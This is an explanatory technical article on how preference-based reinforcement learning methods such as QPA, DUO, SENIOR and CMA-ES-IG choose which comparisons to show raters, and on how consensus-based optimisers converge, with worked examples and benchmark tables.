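Weighting reward error by visits can favour queries about a region where the error is smaller, as in this example, which is not from the paper. A policy spends 95 per cent of its time in region A and 5 per cent in region B. The reward error is 0.4 in A and 1.0 in B, so the average weighted by visits is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.43. Suppose the next few queries can halve the error in one of the regions. Cutting it in A from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the weighted average by 0.19, while cutting it in B from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers the average by only 0.025.

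A rule that weighted accuracy in the two regions equally would choose B, because halving the error there lowers the unweighted average error by 0.25, compared with 0.10 for A. The reward model would become more accurate overall, but the policy would get almost no benefit in the region where it spends nearly all its time.

### How well QPA works

Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six walking, running and standing tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) and three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, both standard simulation benchmarks. A perfect simulated teacher answered the queries. They compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a 2022 method that adds the reward model's own confident predictions to the training data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs at the end of training. The robot-arm figures are success rates, and the others are total rewards per episode.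 The last column shows what SAC achieved with the true reward.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Cheetah run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
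| Quadruped run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Door unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% |
| Drawer open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |
| Door open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods on every task, but the strength of the evidence varies. On Walker walk, its lead over PEBBLE is large compared with the variation between runs. QPA scored 672 with 60 queries, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. On Quadruped walk, QPA's lead of 179 points is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 300. For the robot arm, QPA leads PEBBLE by 5 to 7 percentage points, and most of the standard deviations are around 40.

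Later results for the robot arm are less favourable to QPA. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, ran QPA and PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks, and both averaged 53 per cent success after a million steps. QPA did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80 per cent against 42) and much worse at closing a window (26 against 60). On Door unlock, QPA achieved 28 per cent and PEBBLE 52, the reverse of Hu and colleagues' result. Ni and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries on that task, half as many as Hu and colleagues did, which may account for some of the difference. Recency seems to help reliably in the locomotion tasks, but not in manipulation.

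All these results come from perfect teachers, which suits QPA, because segments from ten recent trajectories are often similar.

Hu and colleagues also ran one test with human labellers, two members of the research team, who gave 100 answers on Cheetah run. The task is to make a simulated two-legged animal run forwards, and QPA again learned noticeably faster than PEBBLE. The labellers could skip pairs they found hard to judge, and skipped pairs didn't count towards the 100, so the result doesn't show how much of their time went on pairs that were too similar to compare.

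Human answers also produced more natural running. The simulated teacher rewards only forward speed, so it preferred an animal sliding along while lying down to one standing still. The agent trained on its answers moved more aggressively and sometimes rolled over.

### When recent queries trap the policy

Suppose that region B in the example holds the better behaviour, with a true reward of 1.0 per step compared with 0.6 in A. The reward model underestimates both regions, scoring A at 0.2 and B at 0, which matches the errors of 0.4 and 1.0 above. The policy currently earns a true reward of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.62 per step.

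A rule that minimises the visitation-weighted error directs its queries to A, whose score rises to 0.4. B now scores even lower relative to A, so the policy visits it less often, say 1 per cent of the time. The true reward falls from 0.62 to 0.604, even though the weighted error falls from 0.43 to 0.21. Halving the error in B would now lower the weighted error by only 0.005, so the rule gives B even lower priority.

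If the queries had gone to B instead, its score would have risen to 0.5, above A's 0.2. The policy would then have moved to B, where the true reward is 1.0.

This problem arises only when the reward model underestimates a behaviour. If the model had given B a score of 2.0, its error would also have been 1.0, but the policy would have moved to B, recent trajectories would have included many segments from B, and raters would have corrected the score. Querying recent trajectories therefore defends well against reward-model overoptimisation, but does little to correct low scores for good behaviour.

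QPA picks recent segments at random, without calculating weighted errors, so its queries still include B occasionally. To learn that B is better than A, the reward model needs a comparison between the two. If 5 per cent of recent segments lie in B, a random pair has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing one segment from each region, and a session of 10 queries has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such pair. If only 1 per cent lie in B, the chance for the session falls to 18 per cent. Early queries therefore matter a great deal, because the policy is still visiting regions that it will later abandon.

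Hu and colleagues tested drawing 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from the entire replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell in both cases. They argue that old trajectories contain high-reward behaviour only by chance, so querying them wastes feedback that could have guided the current policy.

This result doesn't rule out the trap. The additional queries were sampled at random from the agent's past behaviour, most of which is worse than its current behaviour. In the example, if the agent has never spent more than 5 per cent of its time in B, random segments from the entire buffer will show B no more often than recent ones do. The ablation is evidence against random old queries in tasks where a policy can improve gradually, but it doesn't test queries chosen to show promising behaviour the policy has neglected.

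QPA relies on the policy to find such behaviour. SAC rewards a policy for varying its actions as well as for collecting reward, so the policy tries things that the reward model doesn't yet score highly. When Hu and colleagues removed this incentive, performance suffered. They treat exploration by the agent and exploration by the queries as separate problems, and in QPA the agent's exploration supplies the variety in the queries. Driss and colleagues instead train several distinct policies and compare their recent trajectories, and they tested this method directly against QPA.

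### Combining recency with uncertainty and novelty

Later methods that train a single policy try to keep queries relevant without limiting them to what the policy already does. In *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) concentrated feedback on behaviour close to the current policy and found that encouraging diversity within that behaviour made the feedback considerably more efficient.

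Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that reward models are reliable on trajectories that resemble the labelled ones and unreliable when the policy explores something new. Mistakes about behaviour just beyond the current policy are especially harmful because the next update is likely to move the policy there. Their method, the later version of Proximal Policy Exploration, sends the agent into nearby regions it has rarely sampled and queries a mix of trajectories that do and don't resemble the labelled data. They report that it used both feedback and simulator time more efficiently than competing methods on continuous control tasks.

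In the example, this would help if B bordered A, since the agent would visit B before the reward model favoured it. It would help less if reaching B required a long sequence of unfamiliar actions.

Another weakness of QPA is that it judges relevance by age, although an old trajectory may still be typical of the current policy and a recent one may not be. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) measures relevance directly. It sums the log probabilities that the current policy assigns to the actions in each stored trajectory, converts each sum to a number of standard deviations above or below the buffer's average, and samples trajectories in proportion to that number. A trajectory 1.5 standard deviations above the average is three times as likely to be chosen as one that is 0.5 above, and those below the average are never chosen.

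DUO then cuts these trajectories into segments, pairs them at random and filters the pairs for uncertainty. It discards any pair for which all three reward models favour the same segment, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted chance that the first segment is preferred. If the models predict 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the gap is 0.5. Two nearly identical segments might get predictions of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, a gap of only 0.02, so the pair would rank low.

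The last stage removes redundant queries from the batch. DUO represents each pair by its predicted difference in reward at every step, groups similar pairs together and keeps one from each group. Feng and colleagues chose this representation because a buffer can contain many visibly different kinds of bad behaviour. A filter based on appearance could fill the batch with comparisons between them, whereas one based on predicted rewards may group those comparisons as near-duplicates.

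DUO was tested against QPA, PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on three locomotion tasks and four Meta-World robot-arm tasks. On the locomotion tasks it outperformed nearly all the other methods, though it did slightly worse than QPA on Cheetah run. On Quadruped walk it came close to SAC trained with the true reward. It did best on three of the four robot-arm tasks. On the fourth, Door open, all the methods reached similar final success rates, but DUO needed about 2,760 queries while the others used almost their entire query budgets. Removing any one of DUO's three components worsened its performance.

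Some of DUO's advantage could have come from timing, because its redundancy filter leaves fewer queries in each session and its query budget therefore lasts further into training. Feng and colleagues repeated the Quadruped walk experiment with the other methods' queries spread over a similar period. All of those methods improved, but DUO still did best. Their improvement suggests that it helps to keep asking questions as the policy changes, whichever rule selects them.

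Feng and colleagues also tested DUO with *B-Pref*'s imperfect teachers. On Quadruped walk, DUO kept its lead over almost all the other methods, but did slightly worse than QPA when the teacher gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. They then asked one person, who already knew the task, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg, answering 150 queries each for DUO and PEBBLE. The robot trained with DUO performed the movement in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly managed to stand up. This is encouraging, but with a single rater and no comparison with QPA, it doesn't show what DUO's additional filters contribute beyond recent queries when people answer.

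### Selecting for visible movement

SENIOR, a method by Ni and colleagues, samples pairs at random from the entire replay buffer, without favouring recent ones, and keeps the 30 per cent in which the robot's hand moves most. It filters for movement because a segment in which the hand stays still shows the rater little about the task, even if an ensemble is uncertain about it. It measures movement by estimating how densely the hand's positions cluster within each segment. A hand that stays in one place produces a dense cluster and gets a low score.

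SENIOR then picks the remaining pairs in which the two movements differ most in direction. It uses principal component analysis to find the line along which each segment's points are most spread out, takes that line as the segment's main direction, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A low cosine counts as a large difference. The published formula has a flaw, because the analysis doesn't identify which way the hand moved along the line. Two hands moving the same way can therefore get a cosine of either 1 or −1, and with −1 the program would treat them as opposites.

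SENIOR also changes how the agent explores. It adds a bonus for visiting positions that are common in the labelled comparisons but rare in the agent's own experience, and the bonus shrinks as training goes on. In the lock-turning task, this concentrated the agent's movements around the lock within 200,000 steps, while RUNE, an earlier method that gives a bonus for reward uncertainty, did not. Unlike QPA, which chooses queries to match the policy's current behaviour, SENIOR in effect tries to steer the policy towards behaviour that the queries already cover.

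Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate on the six Meta-World tasks from 53 to 86 per cent. Adding it to MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the Q-function predicts preferences, raised the average from 54 to 97 per cent. On the lock-turning task, SENIOR with MRN succeeded almost every time after 250 queries, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

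The selection rule and the exploration bonus each improved on MRN when used alone, and combining them worked best. The rule contributed most to turning the lock, and the bonus contributed most to pressing the handle. The rule helped even though it doesn't favour recent behaviour, so misalignment is unlikely to be the main obstacle in every task. For a robot arm, choosing segments that show the arm doing something may matter more.

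Ni and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a physical arm, where SENIOR opened a real door in 17 of 20 attempts and QPA in 6 of 20. This tested how well the policies transfer from simulation rather than how well the methods learn from people, because a program still answered the preference queries during training.

SENIOR's central claim remains untested because its experiments used a perfect teacher. Ni and colleagues argue that people find pairs with clear, contrasting movements easier to judge and so mislabel fewer of them, but the teacher was a program that compares true rewards, which makes no mistakes on difficult pairs either. The gains must have come from something else, such as segments that reveal more about the task. Ni and colleagues also ran a test with 10 per cent of the answers made wrong, and performance dropped sharply for both QPA and SENIOR's selection rule. But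 these errors were equally common on easy and difficult pairs, so choosing easier pairs could not have reduced them.

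## How optimisers converge on one answer, and what that does to comparisons

Recency, uncertainty and visible movement are criteria for choosing among existing behaviours, so none of them will yield an informative pair if those behaviours have become nearly identical. A single policy's behaviours can converge like this during training, but optimisers that improve a whole population of candidates at once can converge faster, and some do so by design. In consensus-based optimisation, for example, a short formula controls how quickly the candidates converge, and it can be used to estimate how quickly comparisons between them become less informative.

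### One step of consensus-based optimisation

Pinnau, Totzeck and colleagues introduced consensus-based optimisation in 2017. It suits problems in which a program can score a candidate but can't calculate a gradient, which would show how to adjust the candidate to improve its score. The method treats each candidate as a particle, a point in d-dimensional space. The point's coordinates might be two controller settings or all the parameters of a policy. A function F gives each particle a loss, and lower is better. To search for behaviour that a reward model favours, one would set F to the negative of the learned reward.

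At each step the program gives every particle the weight exp(−βF), where F is the particle's loss, and computes m, the weighted mean of the particles' positions. Suppose three particles lie on a line at 0, 4 and 10, with losses of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, and the weighted mean is 1.39. A larger β makes the weights favour low losses more sharply. With β = 5, the best particle has more than 99 per cent of the weight and the mean is 0.03.

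The program then moves every particle part of the way towards the mean. If it moves them halfway, the three particles land at 0.69, 2.69 and 5.69, and every gap between them has halved. Finally it adds random noise in proportion to each particle's distance from the mean. The full update is

xᵢ ← xᵢ − λ(xᵢ − m) + σ‖xᵢ − m‖εᵢ

where λ is the strength of the pull (0.5 in the example), σ is the strength of the noise, and εᵢ is a fresh vector of d independent standard normal numbers. A particle far from the mean explores widely, and one close to it barely moves. When all the particles have met at one point, both the pull and the noise are zero and the search stops.

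The method is meant to converge, since a population that stayed spread out would not have settled on an answer. Bungert, Roith and Wacker (2023) explain in *Polarized consensus-based dynamics for optimization and sampling* that the first convergence proof shows that the particles' variance shrinks to zero, and then that they meet close to the global minimum of F if β is large enough. If F measures exactly what the user wants, there is little reason to keep a second-best candidate. Convergence becomes a problem when the same population has to supply the options for preference queries about a reward that is still uncertain.

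### How fast the comparisons lose value

The rate of convergence is easy to calculate if the mean stays fixed. Subtracting m from both sides of the update gives

x′ − m = (1 − λ)(x − m) + σ‖x − m‖ε

where x′ is the new position. In the expected squared length, the cross term vanishes because ε averages zero, and the expected value of ‖ε‖² is d. This leaves

E‖x′ − m‖² = [(1 − λ)² + dσ²] ‖x − m‖²

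With λ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and d = 2, the factor in brackets is 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33. After five steps, the expected squared distance is 0.33⁵, or about 0.4 per cent, of its starting value.

The following is an inference from these formulas, not a result from the cited papers. Two particles can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the mean, so the squared separation between them falls at about the same rate. For near-copies, an answer carries about s²/8 nats of information, where s is the uncertainty about the reward difference. If the reward is smooth, s shrinks in proportion to the separation, so comparisons between particles also lose about two-thirds of their information at each step. If a pair starts with s = 0.5, an answer carries about 0.03 nats. Five steps later it carries about 0.0001, and a rater would have to answer roughly 250 such queries to provide as much information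 as the first one did. This loss would not show up in tests with a perfect simulated teacher, which answers correctly however small the reward difference is.

The inference is weaker for rewards that change abruptly. A tiny change in a walking robot's parameters may determine whether it falls over, and people would easily see the difference. The mean also moves in practice, especially early in a search, so 0.33 describes the late stage better than the beginning.

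The number of dimensions, d, also matters because the noise adds dσ² to the factor. With λ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the factor rises from 0.97 in 18 dimensions to 1.01 in 19, which makes the expected squared distance grow instead of shrink. Later versions of the method avoid this by scaling the noise in each coordinate by that coordinate's distance from the mean, which makes the factor (1 − λ)² + σ² in any number of dimensions.

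A factor above 1 doesn't guarantee that the population stays diverse. Bungert and colleagues' ten-dimensional experiments used a pull of 0.01 per step and coordinate noise equivalent to σ = 0.75 in the formula above, which gives a factor of 1.54. But the average grows only because a few particles are thrown far out. By the same fixed-mean reasoning, the typical distance in each coordinate shrinks by about 22 per cent per step, so most particles still gather.

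### Letting a population settle in several places

Bungert and colleagues wanted to find several minima in one search, but ordinary consensus-based optimisation pulls all the particles towards their weighted mean. If half the particles have settled around a global minimum at −3 and the other half around another at 3, that mean is 0, where the loss may be high.

Their polarised version computes a separate mean for each particle. It multiplies the weight of particle j in the mean for particle i by a kernel, a function that falls with the distance between the two:

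k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2κ²)

The width κ sets how far a particle's influence reaches. With κ = 1, the group at −3 has a weight of about 0.00000002 in the mean for a particle at 3, so the groups have almost no effect on each other. With κ = 6, the weight is 0.61 and that particle's mean is about 0.7, so the groups merge. Bungert and colleagues compare this to models of opinion formation in which people respond only to views close enough to their own.

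Computing a mean for every particle takes on the order of J² operations for J particles. The clustered version needs fewer operations because it uses a smaller number of cluster centres. For each particle, it keeps the probability that the particle belongs to each cluster. It moves each centre to the weighted mean of its likely members, and pulls each particle towards an average of the centres weighted by that particle's probabilities.

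The clustered version pushes each particle towards a single cluster by dividing each of the particle's probabilities by the largest one and raising the result to a power α. Suppose a particle has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two clusters and the kernel weights both centres equally. With α = 5, one update changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, and a second puts the particle almost entirely in the first cluster. The starting probabilities have to be random, because if they were all equal, every centre would sit at the same mean and the method would reduce to ordinary consensus-based optimisation.

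Bungert and colleagues tested the methods on a function with three global minima and many shallow local ones. They counted a minimum as found if one of the final means lay within 0.25 of it in every coordinate. The table shows the percentage of 100 runs that found at least one, at least two or all three minima.

| Dimensions | Method | Particles | One or more | Two or more | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
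| 2 | Ordinary | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Polarised, κ = 0.1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 2 | Polarised, κ = 1 | 200 | 100 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 400 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Polarised, κ = 0.1 | 400 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Polarised, κ = 0.01 | 400 | 79 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | Clustered, κ = 0.1 | 400 | 100 | 96 | 39 |
| 30 | Clustered, κ = 1 | 1,600 | 97 | 57 | 4 |

In two dimensions, the polarised version works well if κ is small and there are enough particles. With only 25 particles and κ = 0.1, it found at least one minimum in only 33 per cent of runs. In ten dimensions it hardly ever found more than one minimum, while the clustered version often found all three. The clustered version also became less reliable in thirty dimensions, even with four times as many particles.

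The kernel's shape also mattered. On another function with three global minima, particles using a kernel that cut off all influence beyond a fixed distance found all three, but many got stuck at poor points. Kernels that fade gradually did better. For functions with several minima, the evidence is entirely experimental, because the paper's convergence theorem covers only strongly convex functions, which have a single minimum.

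If the optimiser kept several groups, particles within each group would still become near-copies, so the program would have to draw the two options from different groups. With three groups of equal size, about two-thirds of random pairs would combine different groups. These pairs could be valuable when F comes from a reward model, because particles at different optima may have similar learned rewards but behave differently, and reward functions that fit the answers so far may rank them differently. But there are only three ways to pair three groups, and once raters have settled those comparisons, new queries within or between the same groups will provide little information.

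### Scope, sharpness and noise

Ackermann and Peluchetti (2026), in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers*, write several such methods as one update with different settings:

xᵢ ← μxᵢ + λmᵢ + σ g(xᵢ − mᵢ) εᵢ

Each particle i has a weighted mean, mᵢ, in which particle j's weight is proportional to Ψ(F(xⱼ)) Kᵢⱼ. Ψ turns a loss into a weight, Kᵢⱼ sets how much particle j influences particle i, and g sets how the noise depends on distance. Ordinary consensus-based optimisation has μ = 1 − λ. With μ = 0 and λ = 1, the update discards the old positions and draws a new population around the mean. Evolution strategies and optimisation via integration (OVI) also work this way. Ackermann and Peluchetti show that OVI is identical to a method called consensus hopping.

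| Method | Influence | Weight given to a loss | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | All particles | Falls in a straight line | Constant |
| OVI | All particles | exp(−βF) | Constant |
| Consensus-based | All particles | exp(−βF) | Proportional to distance from the mean |
| Polarised | Mostly neighbours | exp(−βF) | Proportional to distance from the local mean |
| Clustered | Mostly the same cluster | exp(−βF) | Proportional to distance from the particle's own mean |

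The number of groups that can form depends on how many others each particle influences. If every particle influences every other equally, the population can gather only around a single mean.

The sharpness β doesn't appear in the contraction factor, so with a fixed mean it determines where the particles gather rather than how fast. In the polarised version, a larger β also weakens the effect of the kernel. Bungert and colleagues show that using a Gaussian kernel is equivalent to adding a penalty of ‖x − y‖² / 2κ²β to the loss of a particle at y when computing the weighted mean for a particle at x, and this penalty shrinks as β grows.

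This may partly explain the failure in ten dimensions. In the two-dimensional test β was always 1, but in the ten-dimensional one it started at 30 and rose by 1 per cent at each step. With κ = 0.1, a particle 3 units away starts with a penalty of 15, which falls to about 0.0007 by the thousandth step. The local mean then lies near the best particle almost regardless of how far away that particle is, much as it would without a kernel. Ackermann and Peluchetti attribute the failure to neighbourhoods being hard to define in many dimensions. The two explanations can't be separated using these experiments, because the dimension and the β schedule changed together.

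Noise determines whether any spread survives. Proportional noise dies away as the particles meet, whereas constant noise does not. With a fixed mean and constant noise σ per coordinate, the expected squared distance settles at

dσ² / [1 − (1 − λ)²]

For λ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and d = 2 this is 0.107. A population that starts at a squared distance of 1 therefore settles at about 0.1, while one with proportional noise falls to 0.004 after five steps. Ackermann and Peluchetti used constant noise for all the consensus methods in their robot experiments because they found it helped prevent premature convergence on poor policies. For preference queries, constant noise would limit how similar two options can become. But the remaining differences are random variations around one solution, so raters would be comparing versions of a single strategy.

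The spread can also follow the objective. In consensus-based sampling, a related method that Bungert and colleagues also polarised, the noise depends on the weighted spread of the population, which prevents full collapse. The method is meant to distribute particles in proportion to exp(−F), with more of them where the loss F is low. If F is minus a learned reward and this target distribution is a two-dimensional Gaussian, two random particles differ in learned reward by 1 on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would choose the better option about 73 per cent of the time at that gap, if the learned reward is right.

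Bungert and colleagues sampled from mixtures of two Gaussians. When the Gaussians were well separated, the ordinary method found only one of them, while the polarised method covered both with little apparent bias. When they were closer together, the ordinary method failed to isolate either, and the polarised method separated them but gave a distorted sample.

### Hybrid methods and several optima

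Methods that resample around one mean work better in high dimensions than particle methods do, but they find only one optimum. Ackermann and Peluchetti combine the two approaches. Their SchedPol begins with OVI to reach a promising region quickly, then at a fixed time reduces λ and switches to clustered consensus-based optimisation. AdaPol determines the switch automatically by dividing the particles between the two strategies according to how often each has recently produced candidates ranked near the top of the population.

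On four simulated robot tasks with about 1,000 policy parameters each, AdaPol tended to score higher than the other consensus-based methods. Model merging provided a more direct test of the value of several optima. It combines fine-tuned versions of one language model by adding weighted changes to its parameters. Ackermann and Peluchetti merged three versions of Mistral 7B, which required choosing 33 weights.

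Scoring each candidate on a full set of mathematics questions would have taken a lot of compute, so they used only 64, machine-translated into Japanese. Only some of the weightings that did well on those 64 also did well on other questions. Finding several good candidates and checking only those on the full training set at the end would therefore take much less compute than scoring every candidate on it. They measured final accuracy on 250 separate questions.

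Which method did best depended on the starting point. When the search began with weights between 0.5 and 0.8, a good region, clustered consensus significantly outperformed OVI. When it began near zero, clustered consensus did worse than OVI. SchedPol and AdaPol were competitive in both cases. None of the methods matched an earlier evolutionary search that had scored each candidate on 1,096 questions. Ackermann and Peluchetti attribute this to overfitting. The result supports searching for several optima, but they report accuracy, not how many distinct optima each method kept.

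The set-up resembles preference learning in that the 64 questions are a quick but imperfect objective, like a reward model, and the full training set is a slower check, like a rater. If the optimiser keeps several candidates, the slower check can be used to choose between them.

Their other hybrid, ES-OVI, takes a weighted average of the evolution strategies and OVI gradients. It still ends with one solution, but the weights control which kind. Evolution strategies minimise the average loss around a point, so they favour broad basins, while OVI gives more weight to sharp dips. On a standard test function whose true minimum is at (1, 1), evolution strategies with strong noise drifted towards a flat valley near (0, 0), OVI with β = 1 stayed closer to the true minimum, and ES-OVI ended between them. Ackermann and Peluchetti suggest leaning towards evolution strategies when F may be inaccurate.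 That advice could apply to a learned reward, where a narrow peak may be an error in the model, although they didn't test it on one.

### When a person has to do the comparing

All the experiments in these two papers use objectives that a computer can evaluate, without human raters. They show how populations converge and how to keep their members apart, but they do not test whether people find the surviving candidates easier to compare or whether people's answers improve a reward model.

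In *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, the paper behind the GLISp method, Bemporad and Piga (2019) consider particle swarm optimisation especially unsuitable for human judgement, because the particles move partly at random and nothing in the method keeps the number of comparisons small. Particle swarm optimisation also moves a population towards its best members, and a person could run it in principle, since it needs to know only which of two candidates is better. Bemporad and Piga base their objection on the method's design and don't report an experiment.

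Suppose 50 particles move 100 times, and after each move a person compares each particle's new position with the best it has held so far. The person would have to give 5,000 answers, which at four seconds each would take more than five hours of continuous work. Most of the late answers would concern particles that had already drawn close together.

Consensus-based optimisation couldn't run on such answers, because the weights exp(−βF) require numerical losses. A reward model can supply them, and the optimiser can then evaluate any number of candidates without using the raters' time. A merging run by Ackermann and Peluchetti, with 128 particles and 60 generations, scored 7,680 candidates. The objection therefore applies much less to a rater who answers occasional queries to improve a reward model than to one who replaces the objective. With a reward model, the number of evaluations no longer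 matters to the rater, but the candidates still become harder to tell apart.

In Bemporad and Piga's alternative, the user compares one new candidate at a time with the best found so far. The method fits a surrogate, an easy-to-compute approximation of the user's unknown objective, to all the earlier answers, but lets it contradict some of them in case the user was inconsistent. One of its two rules for choosing the next candidate balances a good predicted score against distance from everything already tried. The distance term doesn't depend on the surrogate, so it encourages exploration even when the surrogate is wrong. Consensus-based optimisation has no such term, and once all its particles have met at a single point, the update can't separate them.

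## Queries chosen for both information and quality

Choosing queries by expected information gain avoids the near-identical options that optimisers produce, but it ignores how good the options are. A rater may therefore keep judging mediocre behaviour long after the program has learned how to do better. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, explain this problem geometrically and combine information gain with optimisation to avoid it.

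### Why informative queries can look mediocre

They describe each behaviour by d numbers, called features, such as the speed and height at which a robot hands over a cup. The user's reward is a weighted sum of these features, R = ω·Φ, where Φ is the list of features and ω the list of weights. All available behaviours lie in the unit ball, so no Φ is longer than 1. If ω also has length 1, the best behaviour points in the same direction as ω and has a reward of 1, while the worst has −1.

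Information gain is the difference between two entropies. The first is highest when the program's current estimate, ω̂, gives both options the same reward:

ω̂·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) = 0

The line joining the options is therefore at right angles to ω̂. The second entropy is lowest when the user has a clear preference, which favours options that are far apart. The points furthest apart in a ball are the two ends of a diameter. If the diameter is at right angles to ω̂, both ends have an estimated reward of zero, halfway between the best and the worst.

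As the estimate approaches the truth, the true rewards of these options approach zero too. Suppose there are two features and ω̂ is 10 degrees away from ω. The options lie 90 degrees to either side of ω̂, so their true rewards are 0.17 and −0.17. The program could already produce a behaviour with a true reward of 0.98, but it doesn't show the user that behaviour. After teaching the robot for some time, the user is still choosing between two mediocre movements and has no sign that the answers have had any effect.

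These options are also hard to rank. Their rewards differ by only 0.35, so a user who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better one 59 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when the estimate was 45 degrees out. The options become harder to rank as the estimate improves, even though their features stay equally far apart. Dennler and colleagues treat options as easy to rank when their features are far apart, but a user can see that two movements differ without knowing which is better.

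The right-angle condition applies only to the line between the options, so both options could have a high estimated reward. But the ball is narrower there, so at an estimated reward of 0.8, two options can be at most 1.2 apart instead of 2. By the square rule for close comparisons, a pair that far apart would carry about 36 per cent as much information as the pair through the centre. At 0.95, the figure is about 10 per cent. (These percentages follow from the assumptions above and don't appear in the paper.) A program that gives up some information can therefore show much better behaviour.

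### A search that needs only rankings

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) searches directly for behaviour that the user ranks highly. Unlike consensus-based optimisation, it needs only a ranking, so a person can guide it without a reward model. Researchers have applied it to people's preferences in robot navigation and in haptic feedback, which simulates touch.

In each round, the program draws a few candidates from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance C, which sets how widely the candidates spread in each direction. The user ranks them, and the program moves the mean towards the highest-ranked candidates. It also adjusts the covariance so that later candidates vary more in directions that seem to lead to improvement. It bases this adjustment on several rankings by keeping a record of the mean's earlier positions, called the evolution path. For example,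 if the user keeps ranking slow handovers highest and height makes no difference, the mean moves towards slower handovers and the candidates vary more in speed.

As the search goes on, the candidates improve but become more similar. CMA-ES draws them from a Gaussian, which places most samples near its mean, and the Gaussian narrows over time. When its standard deviation is 0.5 in every direction, the rewards of two candidates typically differ by about 0.7. At 0.05, they differ by about 0.07, which makes the user's ranking almost random. CMA-ES still treats this ranking as reliable, so the user's errors can move the search in the wrong direction.

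### Spreading out the candidates

Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG (IG stands for information gain), changes which candidates the user sees. It draws many more samples than a person could rank and divides them into K clusters with the K-means algorithm. K-means starts from K provisional centres, assigns each sample to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The final centres, or centroids, form the query.

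The user's ranking then updates both the Gaussian, as in ordinary CMA-ES, and a posterior over the weights ω. To update the posterior, the program treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the user picks the best of all K options, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that the user ranks them correctly is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. Three options have six possible orders, so one ranking can provide up to ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of information, compared with 0.69 for a choice between two.

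The only idea CMA-ES-IG takes from information gain is that the options in a query should be far apart. Despite its name, it never computes a query's information gain. The posterior estimates what the user wants but does not affect which options the user sees.

With two clusters and a very large number of samples, the centroids in one dimension are always 1.6 standard deviations apart, whereas two random samples fall within half a standard deviation of each other 28 per cent of the time (this calculation is not from the paper). In four dimensions with equal spread in each, the centroids are still only 1.6 apart, while two random samples are typically 2.8 apart. The centroids are no further apart because averaging cancels the differences in the other three directions.

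Clustering therefore prevents accidental near-copies, but it makes the options more distinct on average only if the Gaussian is much longer in one direction than in the others. As the Gaussian shrinks, the centroids get proportionally closer, so clustering can't stop the options from converging. Consistent with this, Dennler and colleagues found that CMA-ES-IG tended to do better when the search started with a wide spread, and CMA-ES when it started with a narrow one.

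### Results with simulated users

Dennler and colleagues first compared CMA-ES-IG with CMA-ES and with queries chosen by information gain, using simulated users with known weights. For each method, 100 users ranked four options 30 times. Their rankings were drawn at random with probabilities given by the choice model, so they made errors when options were nearly identical.

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, and equals 1 when they point the same way. Quality is the average true reward of the options shown. Both figures in the table are averages over the whole course of learning.

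| Features | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain | Quality: CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

CMA-ES-IG showed the best options at every size, and all of its leads in quality were statistically significant. Information gain scored zero partly because options spread evenly around the centre of the ball have an average reward of zero whatever the user wants, even in an early query where one of them is very good.

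Which method gave the most accurate estimates depended on the number of features. With four or eight, information gain was significantly more accurate than CMA-ES-IG, and with eight, plain CMA-ES was too. With 16 or 32, CMA-ES-IG was significantly more accurate than information gain. It was also faster. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG chose a query in 5 milliseconds, while information gain took 6.3 seconds, during which a user would have to wait.

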